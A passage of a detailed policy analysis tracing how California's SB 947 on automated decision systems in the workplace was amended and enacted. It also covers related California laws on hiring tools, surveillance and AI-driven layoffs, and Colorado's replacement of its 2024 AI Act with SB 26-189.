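- It required an independent investigation whenever an ADS output helped an employer decide to discipline or fire someone, however little the output mattered.
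- It banned "predictive behavior analysis", which included software that predicts or infers a worker's behavior, beliefs, personality or emotional state.
- It restricted individualized pay, meaning pay that software sets from data about a particular worker.
- It let workers and their unions sue for damages.

The Chamber's coalition complained that the tougher text undid amendments to SB 7, and it had a point. SB 7 had required a review only when an employer relied primarily on an automated system, and according to the coalition, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had already removed that bill's ban on predicting behavior. The tougher text may have been a bargaining position that gave McNerney and the unions something to concede later, or it may simply have been what the unions wanted.

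McNerney introduced the bill on February 2, 2026. The legislature's record of SB 947 shows ten votes on its substance:

| Date (2026) | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Senate Labor Committee | 3–1 |
| April 20 | Senate Privacy Committee | 7–2 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–2 |
| May 19 | Full Senate | 29–9 |
| June 10 | Assembly Labor Committee | 5–1 |
| June 23 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 10–4 |
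| June 30 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8–3 |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10–4 |
| August 30 | Full Assembly | 53–14 |
| August 31 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 28–10 |

Senate support hardly changed as the bill got weaker. In May, when the bill still covered contractors and let workers sue, the Senate passed it 29 to 9. It passed the much weaker final text 28 to 10. This suggests the later cuts were aimed mostly at Newsom rather than at wavering senators, but it is hard to be sure because the full Assembly never voted on the stronger version.

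### Three versions compared

The table compares SB 7 as it passed, SB 947 as the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment considered it in early June, and the enacted law. The last column gives the date of the version that made each change.

| | SB 7 (September 2025) | SB 947 (June 4, 2026) | Enacted law | Changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Workers and applicants | None | None | February 2 |
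| Contractors and deactivation | Covered | Covered | Not covered | August 21 |
| Review under primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which can use the system's own data | August 21 |
| Output that nobody can corroborate | No specific ban | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it | February 2 |
| Predictive behavior analysis | No general ban | Banned for employment decisions | No general ban | August 21 |
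| Individualized pay | No limit | Restricted | No limit | June 16 |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | Not as the only or main input | No limit | June 16 |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy of 12 months of data, plus the output and supporting evidence | Description of the data | August 21 |
| Lawsuits by workers | No | Yes | No express right | June 16 |
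| Employer has burden of proof | No | No | Yes, for some claims | August 21 |

By June 4 the bill was narrower than the February text. On April 22, legislators replaced the rule about systems that "assist" in a decision with one about relying primarily on such systems. On May 14 they limited the ban on predictive behavior analysis to cases where the employer meant to use the analysis for an employment decision, and dropped personality and emotional state from the definition.

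McNerney made the June 16 cuts himself, a week before the Assembly Privacy Committee heard the bill. The committee's staff said the limit on customer ratings was removed in direct response to the veto message. On June 25, legislators made a change that went against business, replacing a broad exemption for federal contractors with a narrower one for aircraft development and defense work.

On July 2, an amendment changed "predict or take adverse action" to "predict and take adverse action" in the clause that protects workers who exercise their legal rights. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff had proposed the change as a "clarifying technical amendment", but it narrowed the clause considerably.

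The largest cuts came on the Assembly floor on August 21, after the bill had cleared its last committee. Besides the changes in the table, these amendments delayed the law's start to July 1, 2027, and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional. Unions got one substantial concession in return, a clause that shifts the burden of proof to employers. The enacted law is stronger than SB 7 mainly because of that clause and the ban on using uncorroborated output.

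Newsom had said in 2025 that he wanted to assess the privacy agency's rules first. He signed SB 947 three months before those rules were due to take effect, so their results can't have persuaded him. By then the bill had changed and contained neither of the provisions he had criticized most specifically.

### The unions' case

The unions argued that a person should be involved before a worker loses their livelihood, because software makes mistakes and workers often can't reach anyone to correct them. A coalition that included the federation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the advocacy group TechEquity Action conceded that employers have always pushed for higher productivity, but argued that software now let them do it faster, on a larger scale and more secretly. The coalition stressed that employers could keep using these tools as long as people oversaw them.

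For evidence of how common the problem was, the unions relied on the Resume Builder poll of managers, which is a weak source. Their individual cases were better, but most of them fall outside the law that passed:

- Amazon Flex drivers deliver packages as independent contractors. The federation said the app penalizes them for late deliveries even when a traffic jam or a locked gate caused the delay, and can cut them off automatically. The enacted law doesn't cover contractors.
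- ShiftKey is an app through which nurses pick up shifts. McNerney said it works out the lowest wage a nurse is likely to accept from how quickly she responds and which shifts she has ignored. The enacted law doesn't regulate pay.
- Teramind sells software that, according to the federation, can flag an employee as a fraud risk because of debts or spending habits. The enacted law allows this prediction, although an employer that fired someone mainly because of it would need to corroborate it.

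The federation also cited Amazon warehouses, where it said automated speed quotas led workers to skip bathroom breaks. SB 947 can help a warehouse employee whom Amazon fires over a productivity score, but it does not limit the quotas. California passed a separate law on warehouse quotas in 2021.

The unions chose these cases while arguing for a broader bill, so the mismatch shows how much they gave up, not that the law is useless. Gig workers, who the federation said had the least access to a human manager, got none of the law's rights to review and notice.

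### The Chamber's objections and the replies

The Chamber's coalition said it understood the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of software, but that SB 947 was not tailored to that problem. This criticism was fair in April. The coalition pointed out that the bill treated a system that contributed 1 percent to a decision the same as one that contributed 99 percent. The April 22 amendment addressed this by requiring an investigation only for primary reliance on a system.

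The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff warned in June that the new threshold left "some ambiguity" about how anyone would prove that an employer had relied solely or primarily on an ADS. They doubted that a supervisor would ever act on a score without also considering personal experience with the employee. Legislators passed the bill without defining "solely" or "primarily".

The objection about compliance costs was strongest for jobs that a supervisor can't watch. The coalition argued that if software makes the only record of a driver's or remote worker's conduct, an employer might have nothing independent to check it against and so could never use it for discipline. The Judiciary Committee's staff replied that employers would only have to find some other piece of evidence, which "does not seem like a great burden" when someone's livelihood is at stake. This didn't really answer the objection,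 because in some jobs there may be no other evidence. The August amendments addressed this problem by letting the reviewer corroborate an output with the system's own data. But they allowed this for every job, including those where supervisors, coworkers and maintenance logs could easily provide an independent check.

Employers also worried about confidentiality. The June text entitled a fired worker to the evidence the reviewer gathered, the name of the software and its vendor, and any completed impact assessment. The coalition said this could expose witness statements or legal advice and make managers less willing to investigate thoroughly. Committee staff answered that nothing in the bill required an employer to reveal confidential communications. The staff overstated their case, since the bill expressly required employers to hand over corroborating information and listed witness interviews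 as an example. Legislators removed the whole disclosure requirement rather than write an exception for confidential material, and a worker can now ask only for a description of their own data.

The coalition also said that a ban on predicting behavior would stop banks from using fraud-detection software that also catches dishonest employees. Opponents feared that the pay clause would prevent employers from rewarding their most productive staff. Senate Labor Committee staff suggested that McNerney might clarify that the pay clause covered cases like ShiftKey. The final version of the bill included neither the ban nor the pay clause.

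### Gig companies and contractors

Uber and Lyft argued that SB 947 conflicted with two existing laws. Proposition 22, a voter-approved ballot measure, already required app companies to offer drivers an appeal against deactivation. AB 1340, a 2025 law, let rideshare drivers unionize while remaining contractors and required bargaining over deactivations. The companies said that a fixed statutory process would undercut those negotiations. The Chamber added that a platform sometimes must cut off a contractor immediately, for example to stop a seller of counterfeit goods.

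The Senate Labor Committee's staff asked how the bill could coexist with AB 1340, which covers only rideshare drivers. Exempting those drivers would have resolved the conflict, and an exception for emergencies would have addressed the case of the counterfeit seller. The August 21 amendments instead removed all contractors from the bill's coverage, including nurses on apps like ShiftKey, who have no bargaining rights under AB 1340.

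Even the amendments did not get the companies to support the bill. A Senate analysis, using positions verified five days later on August 26, still listed Uber, Lyft and DoorDash among nearly 90 opponents, against about 40 supporters. Such lists can lag behind an organization's real position, so the companies may have stopped fighting the bill by then.

### Lawsuits and the cost of enforcement

The Chamber's coalition said any misstep would lead to costly litigation, even for the smallest employers. McNerney addressed the main part of this objection on June 16 by removing workers' right to sue. The Judiciary Committee's staff then told legislators that a flood of lawsuits was unlikely, because the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors have limited resources and would probably pursue "only the most egregious cases".

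This reply reassures employers with a prediction that the state will rarely enforce the law, and the cost estimates support that prediction. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 additional cases would cost about $5.1 million, or about $18,000 per case. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. The office assumed that the bill would cover contractors when it estimated the number of complaints, so there may now be fewer, but each case will probably cost no less to investigate.

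The reply also left out the possibility of PAGA suits. If courts allow them under SB 947, the Chamber's fear of litigation will prove better founded than the committee's staff thought. The staff did suggest that McNerney reconsider the reference to punitive damages, given the other remedies available, but the reference remains in the enacted text.

### Whether the law discourages tools that reduce bias

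The coalition's broadest claim was that SB 947 would have a chilling effect on technology and make it harder to develop tools that "help combat bias in decision making". The Judiciary Committee's staff accepted that software might be less biased than people if developers built it well. But they noted that the bill still let employers use such software, and even rely mainly on its output to dismiss someone, as long as a person checked the result.

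The staff also asked ChatGPT to write job application letters for different candidates, an experiment they admitted was unscientific. For a Latina applying to be an attorney, it suggested mentioning her pride in being the first in her family to graduate from college, although nobody had told it that she was. The example shows that a chatbot can repeat a stereotype, but it provides little evidence about software that scores warehouse workers, or about whether such software is more biased than a supervisor. The staff wrote "Who knows for sure?" about that last question.

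The Chamber's argument seems weak as a criticism of the final law. Software that reduces bias would be most useful in hiring, which the law mostly does not cover, and requiring a human check before a dismissal is unlikely to stop anyone from developing such software. The argument is more persuasive against the ban on inferring an employee's protected status, which could hinder bias testing. That ban stayed in the bill through every round of amendments, although a short exception for testing would have fixed the problem.

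### Cities, counties and schools

Public employers got less than business groups did. The League of California Cities and the California State Association of Counties said that nobody had shown them examples of local governments misusing these systems. They argued that union contracts already let public employees appeal discipline, and that the bill would burden small agencies while federal funding was falling. They also disliked the exemption for union contracts. A contract qualifies only if it provides protection from "algorithmic management", which they said could make essential hospital software a subject of bargaining.

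Legislators kept public employers in the bill, and a March 26 amendment specified that it covered transit districts, community colleges and other public bodies. Legislators also removed the provisions for worker lawsuits and the 12-month data copy, which resolved two of the local governments' complaints, but local governments will have to pay for compliance themselves. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff concluded that the state would not have to reimburse them because private employers have the same duties.

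### The rest of the California package

Several related bills did worse than SB 947. AB 1898 would have revived part of SB 7 by requiring employers to tell workers about AI tools used for surveillance or employment decisions. AB 2027 would have stopped employers from using workers' personal information to train AI to replace them. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held both on its suspense file, where it sets aside costly bills and later decides which can proceed. SB 947 went onto the same file on August 5 and came off it on August 13.

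AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions in employment and other areas, was on the Senate's inactive file by August. Newsom signed a companion bill on workplace surveillance, AB 1883, on the same day as SB 947. SB 7's central proposal, a general duty for employers to warn workers before using software to evaluate them, had failed twice in less than a year, first when Newsom vetoed it and then in committee. The privacy agency's rules will require larger private companies to give workers some of that warning.

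## California's other rules on hiring tools, surveillance and AI layoffs

SB 947 mainly protects people who already have a job. California protects applicants through two sets of regulations that state agencies finished shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 7, as National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025) pointed out. The Civil Rights Council's rules apply discrimination law to automated tools and have been in force since October 1, 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules entitle applicants and workers to a notice and an explanation of some automated decisions. Employers that already use such systems must comply by January 1, 2027.

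Newsom signed three related bills on the same day as SB 947. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data, AB 1331 bars surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and SB 951 requires layoff notices to include information about AI.

### Discrimination by hiring tools

The Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main job discrimination law, which covers employers with at least five employees. Its rules define an automated-decision system (ADS) as a computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about an employment benefit. Examples include résumé screening, games that measure reaction time, software that analyzes faces or voices in video interviews, and the targeting of job advertisements.

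This definition sets no minimum for how much the software must influence a decision, unlike SB 947's test of primary reliance. A score that only helped a recruiter decide can still be the basis of a discrimination claim.

The rules prohibit using an ADS or a selection criterion that discriminates on a protected ground, including through disparate impact. They also count an employer's agent as an employer, and define an agent as anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants, even with software. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court had already held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees. A vendor that only sells a program is probably not an agent, but one whose product rejects applicants for its customers might be. *Mobley v. Workday* raises the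 same question.

Under the rules, a court can treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. It can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. Employers don't have to test their tools for bias, and testing is not a complete defense.

An employer might test the hypothetical tool that favored men because it rewarded unbroken work histories, and discover the disparity. If it then removes the feature and tests again, its records will help it in court, but if it keeps using the tool unchanged, the test becomes evidence for the applicant. An employer might therefore prefer not to test. The rules discourage this only by letting the applicant point out that the employer didn't test, and they don't specify how much that should count.

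Employers must keep ADS data for four years, up from two years for personnel records under the old rules. This includes the data applicants supplied, the results, and any data used to customize the tool for that employer. Applicants have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should still exist when they do. The department can pursue the case, or the applicant can get a right-to-sue notice and go to court. A successful applicant can recover lost pay, damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages, so a single case could cost an employer far more than SB 947's $500 penalty.

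The civil rights rules don't require employers to tell applicants about the software, so an applicant may have no reason to suspect it.

### Notice and explanation under the privacy rules

The privacy agency's rules partly fill that gap. They apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, mainly for-profit companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, along with some smaller companies that trade in personal data. In its *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo reminded employers tracking SB 947 that these companies already had new duties under the privacy rules.

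The rules regulate "automated decisionmaking technology" used for significant decisions, which include hiring, promotion, pay, work assignments, suspension and termination. A system counts only if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it for the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
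- have the authority to change the decision

The privacy rules set a stricter standard for a reviewer than SB 947 does, but an employer whose human review meets that standard owes no notice. Under SB 947, the employee gets a notice along with the human review.

Hiring tools often rank applicants, which makes the standard hard to apply. Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. A human was involved in the decisions about those 20 people, but nobody looked at the other 480. The employer probably used the system to reject those 480 without human involvement and owes them the protections in the rules.

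Covered employers must give a pre-use notice that explains why they use the system, what kinds of personal information affect its output, and how they use that output to make decisions. The notice must also describe the person's rights to opt out and to get an explanation.

The right to opt out has large exceptions. An employer doesn't have to offer it if the person can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer also doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will presumably rely on this second exception. It is less likely to cover a tool that predicts how soon an applicant will quit, since someone who leaves after six months may have been able to do the work.

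After a decision, the person can ask for an explanation of the system's logic and how the employer used its output in their case. The employer has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90, and doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

Employers must also write a risk assessment, which workers don't receive, weighing the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy. This duty also covers software that systematically observes applicants or workers to infer their ability or performance, even if a person makes the final decision. A company that turns computer activity into productivity scores may therefore need an assessment even though it doesn't have to give staff a pre-use notice.

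The deadlines are staggered:

- **January 1, 2027:** employers already using automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on notice, opt-out and access.
- **December 31, 2027:** businesses must finish risk assessments for activities that they began before 2026 and have continued. For newer activities, the assessment must come before the activity starts.
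- **April 1, 2028:** businesses must send the agency their first summary information about risk assessments.

The agency and the attorney general enforce the rules. Fines can reach $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 for an intentional one, with periodic adjustments for inflation. Applicants can't sue over a missing notice or explanation.

### One applicant under both sets of rules

Suppose a 58-year-old man with a hand tremor applies in March 2027 for a job at a large retailer's call center in Fresno. A vendor's program reads his résumé, times his reactions in a short game and rejects anyone with a combined score under 70. He scores 64, and nobody at the retailer looks at his application.

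Because no person is involved, the retailer must give him a pre-use notice. He learns from it that software will use his résumé and his performance in the game to decide whether he advances. He asks to opt out, but the retailer refuses because it uses the program only to assess ability to do the job. The retailer can rely on this exception only if the program works and doesn't discriminate.

The civil rights rules may help him more. They specifically state that a test of reaction time or dexterity can disadvantage people with disabilities, and that the employer may have to provide a reasonable accommodation. The retailer could let him skip the game or take a different test. He would usually have to ask, and he might not realize from the notice that his tremor could affect his score.

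After the rejection, he requests an explanation and learns that the program combined his work history with his reaction time, and that the retailer automatically rejected applicants who scored below its cutoff. If the program missed three years of his experience, he can use a separate right under the privacy act to ask the retailer to correct the record. But the retailer doesn't then have to reconsider him, and he has no right to a human appeal because it relied on the other exception.

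To challenge the rejection itself, he needs a discrimination claim. He could argue that the game screened him out because of his disability, or that it rejected older applicants at a higher rate. The retailer should still have his data and other applicants' results, and any bias tests would be relevant. If he shows that the game had a discriminatory effect, the retailer must justify it as necessary for call-center work. He has no discrimination case if the game measures nothing useful and fails people at random.

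If a qualified recruiter reviews every application along with the score, the retailer doesn't have to give him a pre-use notice, an opt-out or an explanation of the automated decision. The same is true of an ordinary local firm with 20 employees, which is too small for the privacy act to cover. Discrimination law still protects him in both cases, but he may never find out that software scored him.

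### Three new laws on surveillance and layoffs

AB 1883, AB 1331 and SB 951 take effect on January 1, 2027, because they don't set their own start dates. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this general rule.

| | AB 1883 | AB 1331 | SB 951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | No surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Layoff notices must describe AI's role if it was a substantial cause |
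| Employers covered | Public and private, of any size | Public and private, of any size | Industrial and commercial sites with at least 75 workers |
| Main exceptions | Safety, to an unclear extent; some aircraft and defense work | Court orders; entry and exit checks; some badges and alarms; some aircraft and defense work | Disasters and war; some seasonal and project work |
| Enforcers | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Labor Commissioner, plus lawsuits by employees, their representatives and local governments |
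| Penalty | Up to $500 per violation | Up to $500 per violation | Back pay and up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |

### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

AB 1883 defines a workplace surveillance tool as anything that collects data on employees' activities, communications, bodies or behavior by means other than a person watching them. Cameras, location trackers and time-tracking programs qualify. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use such a tool on employees if the tool uses AI to recognize, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" or to collect neural data.

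Neural data means information from measuring activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system, such as a driver's brain waves read by a headband. The definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it doesn't cover a watch's estimate of stress from heart rate, though the watch might still break the rule on emotions.

The act doesn't define "emotional state", which will matter for the products employers use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described software that uses webcams to track workers' movements and facial expressions and judge whether they are paying enough attention. An employer could argue that attention is not an emotion. In Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente, said her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scores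 her empathy. Such software might be illegal if it infers how she feels about the caller. Her employer could answer that it measures only how she sounds, which is also why a hoarse voice could lower her score.

The safety exception is even less clear. The act allows a tool that an employer uses "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions for safety reasons, for example with a camera that scans a bus driver's face for anger. An employee could argue that it only confirms that ordinary safety cameras are legal.

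The bill's history partly supports the employee's reading. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. A later version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), exempted tools used to ensure safety, and legislators then removed that exemption. But they left out the earlier, clearer condition, and the comma after "safety" favors the employer's reading. This ambiguity is a serious weakness because an employer can describe a lot of monitoring as a safety measure.

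The ban protects only employees, so a company can still use AI to judge an applicant's enthusiasm in a video interview, subject to the civil rights and privacy rules. It could not use the same program on that person after hiring them.

Legislators also removed broader provisions that restricted facial recognition and banned tools that made inferences from the way a worker walks. They also removed a ban on using surveillance to infer religion, disability or other protected traits, although SB 947 bans employers from doing this with ADS. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee struck the private right of action.

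Even so, the enacted text says that "an employee" may recover the penalty and that the money can go to the employee instead of the state. Employees might seek the $500 under this clause by filing a complaint with the Labor Commissioner. They could also argue that the clause lets them sue, but employers would have a strong counterargument because legislators deliberately deleted that right.

### AB 1331: workplace bathrooms

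AB 1331 prohibits employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms unless a court orders it. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers tools with or without AI, although the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described the bathroom rule as a ban on AI surveillance. California already prohibited employers from recording audio or video of employees in restrooms, so AB 1331 mainly adds protection from other tracking, such as a location signal from a handheld scanner.

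Employees can leave such devices outside unless federal or state law requires the employees to remain available during a break. An employer doesn't violate the act if an employee chooses to bring a device in. Employers can also require a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or access to a locked bathroom, as long as it doesn't record audio or video or contain built-in AI. Smoke detectors and weapon scanners don't count as surveillance tools.

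The most important exception lets an employer check a device for "the one-time entry and exit" of a bathroom. A warehouse can use those two times to calculate how long a worker was inside. It can probably also add the minutes to a measure such as Amazon's "time off task", although SB 947 would require a review if the warehouse then fired the worker mainly because of the total. AB 1331 protects privacy inside the bathroom but does little for workers who skip bathroom breaks to protect their productivity scores.

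According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*, a 2025 version would have protected locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias as well as bathrooms, and prohibited collecting data on how often workers used them. The final act covers only bathrooms.

### How SB 951 shrank

The Cal/WARN Act, California's version of the federal law on mass layoffs, already requires employers to give 60 days' written notice before laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days, closing a site or moving it at least 100 miles. It applies to industrial and commercial sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. The WARN notice goes to the employees, the state's Employment Development Department, the local workforce board, and the heads of the city and county governments.

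SB 951 began as a separate law with stronger rights for workers who lost their jobs to technology. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) still describes this early version, although the enacted text below it is very different. Legislators narrowed the bill in stages:

- In March, the bill required 90 days' notice and barred employers from discharging affected workers during that time. The early version applied to displacement of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and gave those workers a right to bid first on other jobs with the employer.
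- On May 14, the notice period fell to 60 days, for layoffs of at least 25 workers within 30 days. This was the version before the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, in *SB 951* (2026), on June 10.
- On June 22, the threshold rose to 50 workers, the same as in Cal/WARN.
- On July 1, the bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, agreed to move the layoff provisions into Cal/WARN. The new version dropped the right to bid on other jobs and the protection from discharge. Its layoff notices also no longer covered contractors and public employers.
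- By August 31, legislators had removed a duty to notify the state when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

Under the enacted law, an employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its usual layoff notice if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must also state the number, occupations and locations of the affected jobs, the functions it will automate, and the type of technology. The July version also required the employer to name the product or vendor, but the enacted law doesn't. The enacted law gives workers no extra time, pay or job protection.

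The state will publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly statewide count. The Employment Development Department must also report on AI's effects on hiring by January 1, 2028. The report may recommend a notice for employers that stop hiring, but it only has to cover one of four listed subjects. One of those is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without making any recommendation or collecting new data.

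### When AI "substantially" causes a layoff

The June version of the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that this was almost impossible to establish. It noted that employers had filed more than 160 mass layoff notices in New York after the state began asking about AI in 2025, and none of those employers attributed the layoffs solely to AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed, so it broadened the standard, according to its *SB 951* (2026).

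The law doesn't define "substantial part". For example, a call center with 120 agents, who each handle 100 calls a week, might lay off 60 of them after two changes in the same month. It loses a client that accounted for 3,600 weekly calls, the work of 36 agents, and it introduces a chatbot that takes over another 2,400, the work of 24 agents.

The lost client was the larger cause of the layoffs, but the company should still treat them as a technology displacement. The chatbot accounts for 40 percent of them, and without it the company would have laid off only 36 people, too few to require a Cal/WARN notice. The company would have a weak argument that a substantial cause has to be the main one, because legislators wrote "primarily" in SB 947 when they meant the main factor and chose a different word here. Judges also tell California juries in injury cases that a "substantial factor" must be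 more than remote or trivial but doesn't have to be the only cause.

Deciding what number to report is harder. The company could list 24 layoffs as substantially due to AI, or all 60 if it can't separate the agents the chatbot replaced from those who lost their work with the client. Two employers with identical layoffs could report very different numbers, making the state's quarterly count hard to interpret.

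AI can also lead to layoffs without replacing anyone. According to the committee's analysis, Oracle laid off 30,000 employees to help pay for AI infrastructure. SB 951 probably doesn't cover such layoffs, because it applies only when the technology replaces or automates jobs. The layoffs at the payments company Block are closer to what the law targets. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, attributed cuts of about 40 percent of the workforce to AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams". Block could say that reorganization was the real cause, but Dorsey's statement would make it hard to deny that AI was a substantial cause.

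The employer first decides what caused a layoff, and the law doesn't require the state to check. The Labor Commissioner can enforce the notice requirements and examine an employer's records, and a court could decide the cause in a lawsuit. Public statements to investors may be the best evidence against an employer that leaves AI out of its notice.

The penalty for leaving the AI information out of a notice is uncertain. Under Cal/WARN, an employer that fails to give notice is liable for up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, or half the number of days the employee worked there if that is less. It can also owe the state up to $500 a day. But these provisions refer to the basic duty to give notice, and SB 951 put the AI information in a different subdivision without amending them. An employee could argue that a notice without the required information is invalid. An employer that sent everything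 else on time would say it gave notice and owes nothing.

Employers also have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 layoffs announced in 2025 for which employers cited AI. But in a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, which the committee also cites, 59 percent admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers may be less willing to credit AI in a legal notice that lists the automated jobs, because the notice may attract lawsuits and bad publicity. California's count will probably be too low, but the notices will contain details about occupations and job functions that press announcements usually lack. Connecticut has also adopted a layoff disclosure about AI.

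### The bills Newsom vetoed

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed him to sign, according to Johnson. He vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. He did sign AB 1979, which keeps licensed health professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the new laws but said unions still had work to do on AI in health care.

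Newsom also vetoed AB 2656. The bill would have required certain state and local employers to notify a union at least 45 days before developing, buying or requiring the use of generative AI to do work that falls within its members' jobs, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2656*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026) lists the Peace Officers Research Association of California as the sponsor.

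If a county wanted to buy software to draft police reports, AB 2656 would have given the officers' union at least 45 days to object before the purchase. Local governments had argued against SB 951 in part by saying that they already have to negotiate with unions over technology that significantly affects working conditions. They still have that duty, but a union may have to show such an effect first, and by then the county may have signed the contract.

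## Colorado SB 26-189: disclosure in place of the 2024 bias law

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against biased AI, then repealed it two years later, before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Employers must tell applicants and employees when software influenced a decision about them, and after an unfavorable decision, people can correct their data and ask for a human review. The new law drops the duty to guard against discrimination by the software, although discrimination remains illegal under other laws.

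### What the 2024 law would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system's use "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected ground. The word "impact" meant the law also covered unintended bias.

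The act's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This duty applied to developers (the companies that build or sell these systems) and to employers that used the systems. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that followed the act's detailed rules would benefit from a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

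The 2024 law would have required employers to have a written risk-management program and to complete an impact assessment at least once a year. Employers would also have had to notify applicants before using the system, give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and offer them a correction and an appeal. An employer that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Most employers with fewer than 50 workers would have been exempt from the program and the assessments.

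### Why it never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. He objected in his signing statement that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, while discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. That poorly describes employment law, which has recognized disparate impact for decades. The 2024 law was more unusual in requiring companies to look for bias before anyone complained.

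Legislators couldn't agree on a replacement for the 2024 law during a special session in August 2025, so they moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* reports that a working group published a new draft on March 17, 2026, with strong support from Polis. The draft removed most risk-management duties and relied on disclosure, an approach that DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* compares to state privacy laws.

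Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9 to block the 2024 law. It argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) adds that the suit raised equal protection, due process and interstate commerce claims. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side two weeks later, its first such move under President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

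The Justice Department, xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then asked the court for a pause. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the unopposed request on April 27, partly to save the parties the cost of litigating. It didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

The order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final regulations to ask for that injunction. Under the order, only final regulations start the 28 days, although HR Dive (2026) reported that new legislation would too.

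The order also covers any replacement that legislators enacted in the same session. They introduced SB 26-189 four days later, on May 1. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 law and the bill that repealed it.

### Which tools and decisions the new law covers

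The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines automated decision-making technology, Colorado's version of an ADS, as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The definition doesn't require AI, so a simple scoring formula can qualify.

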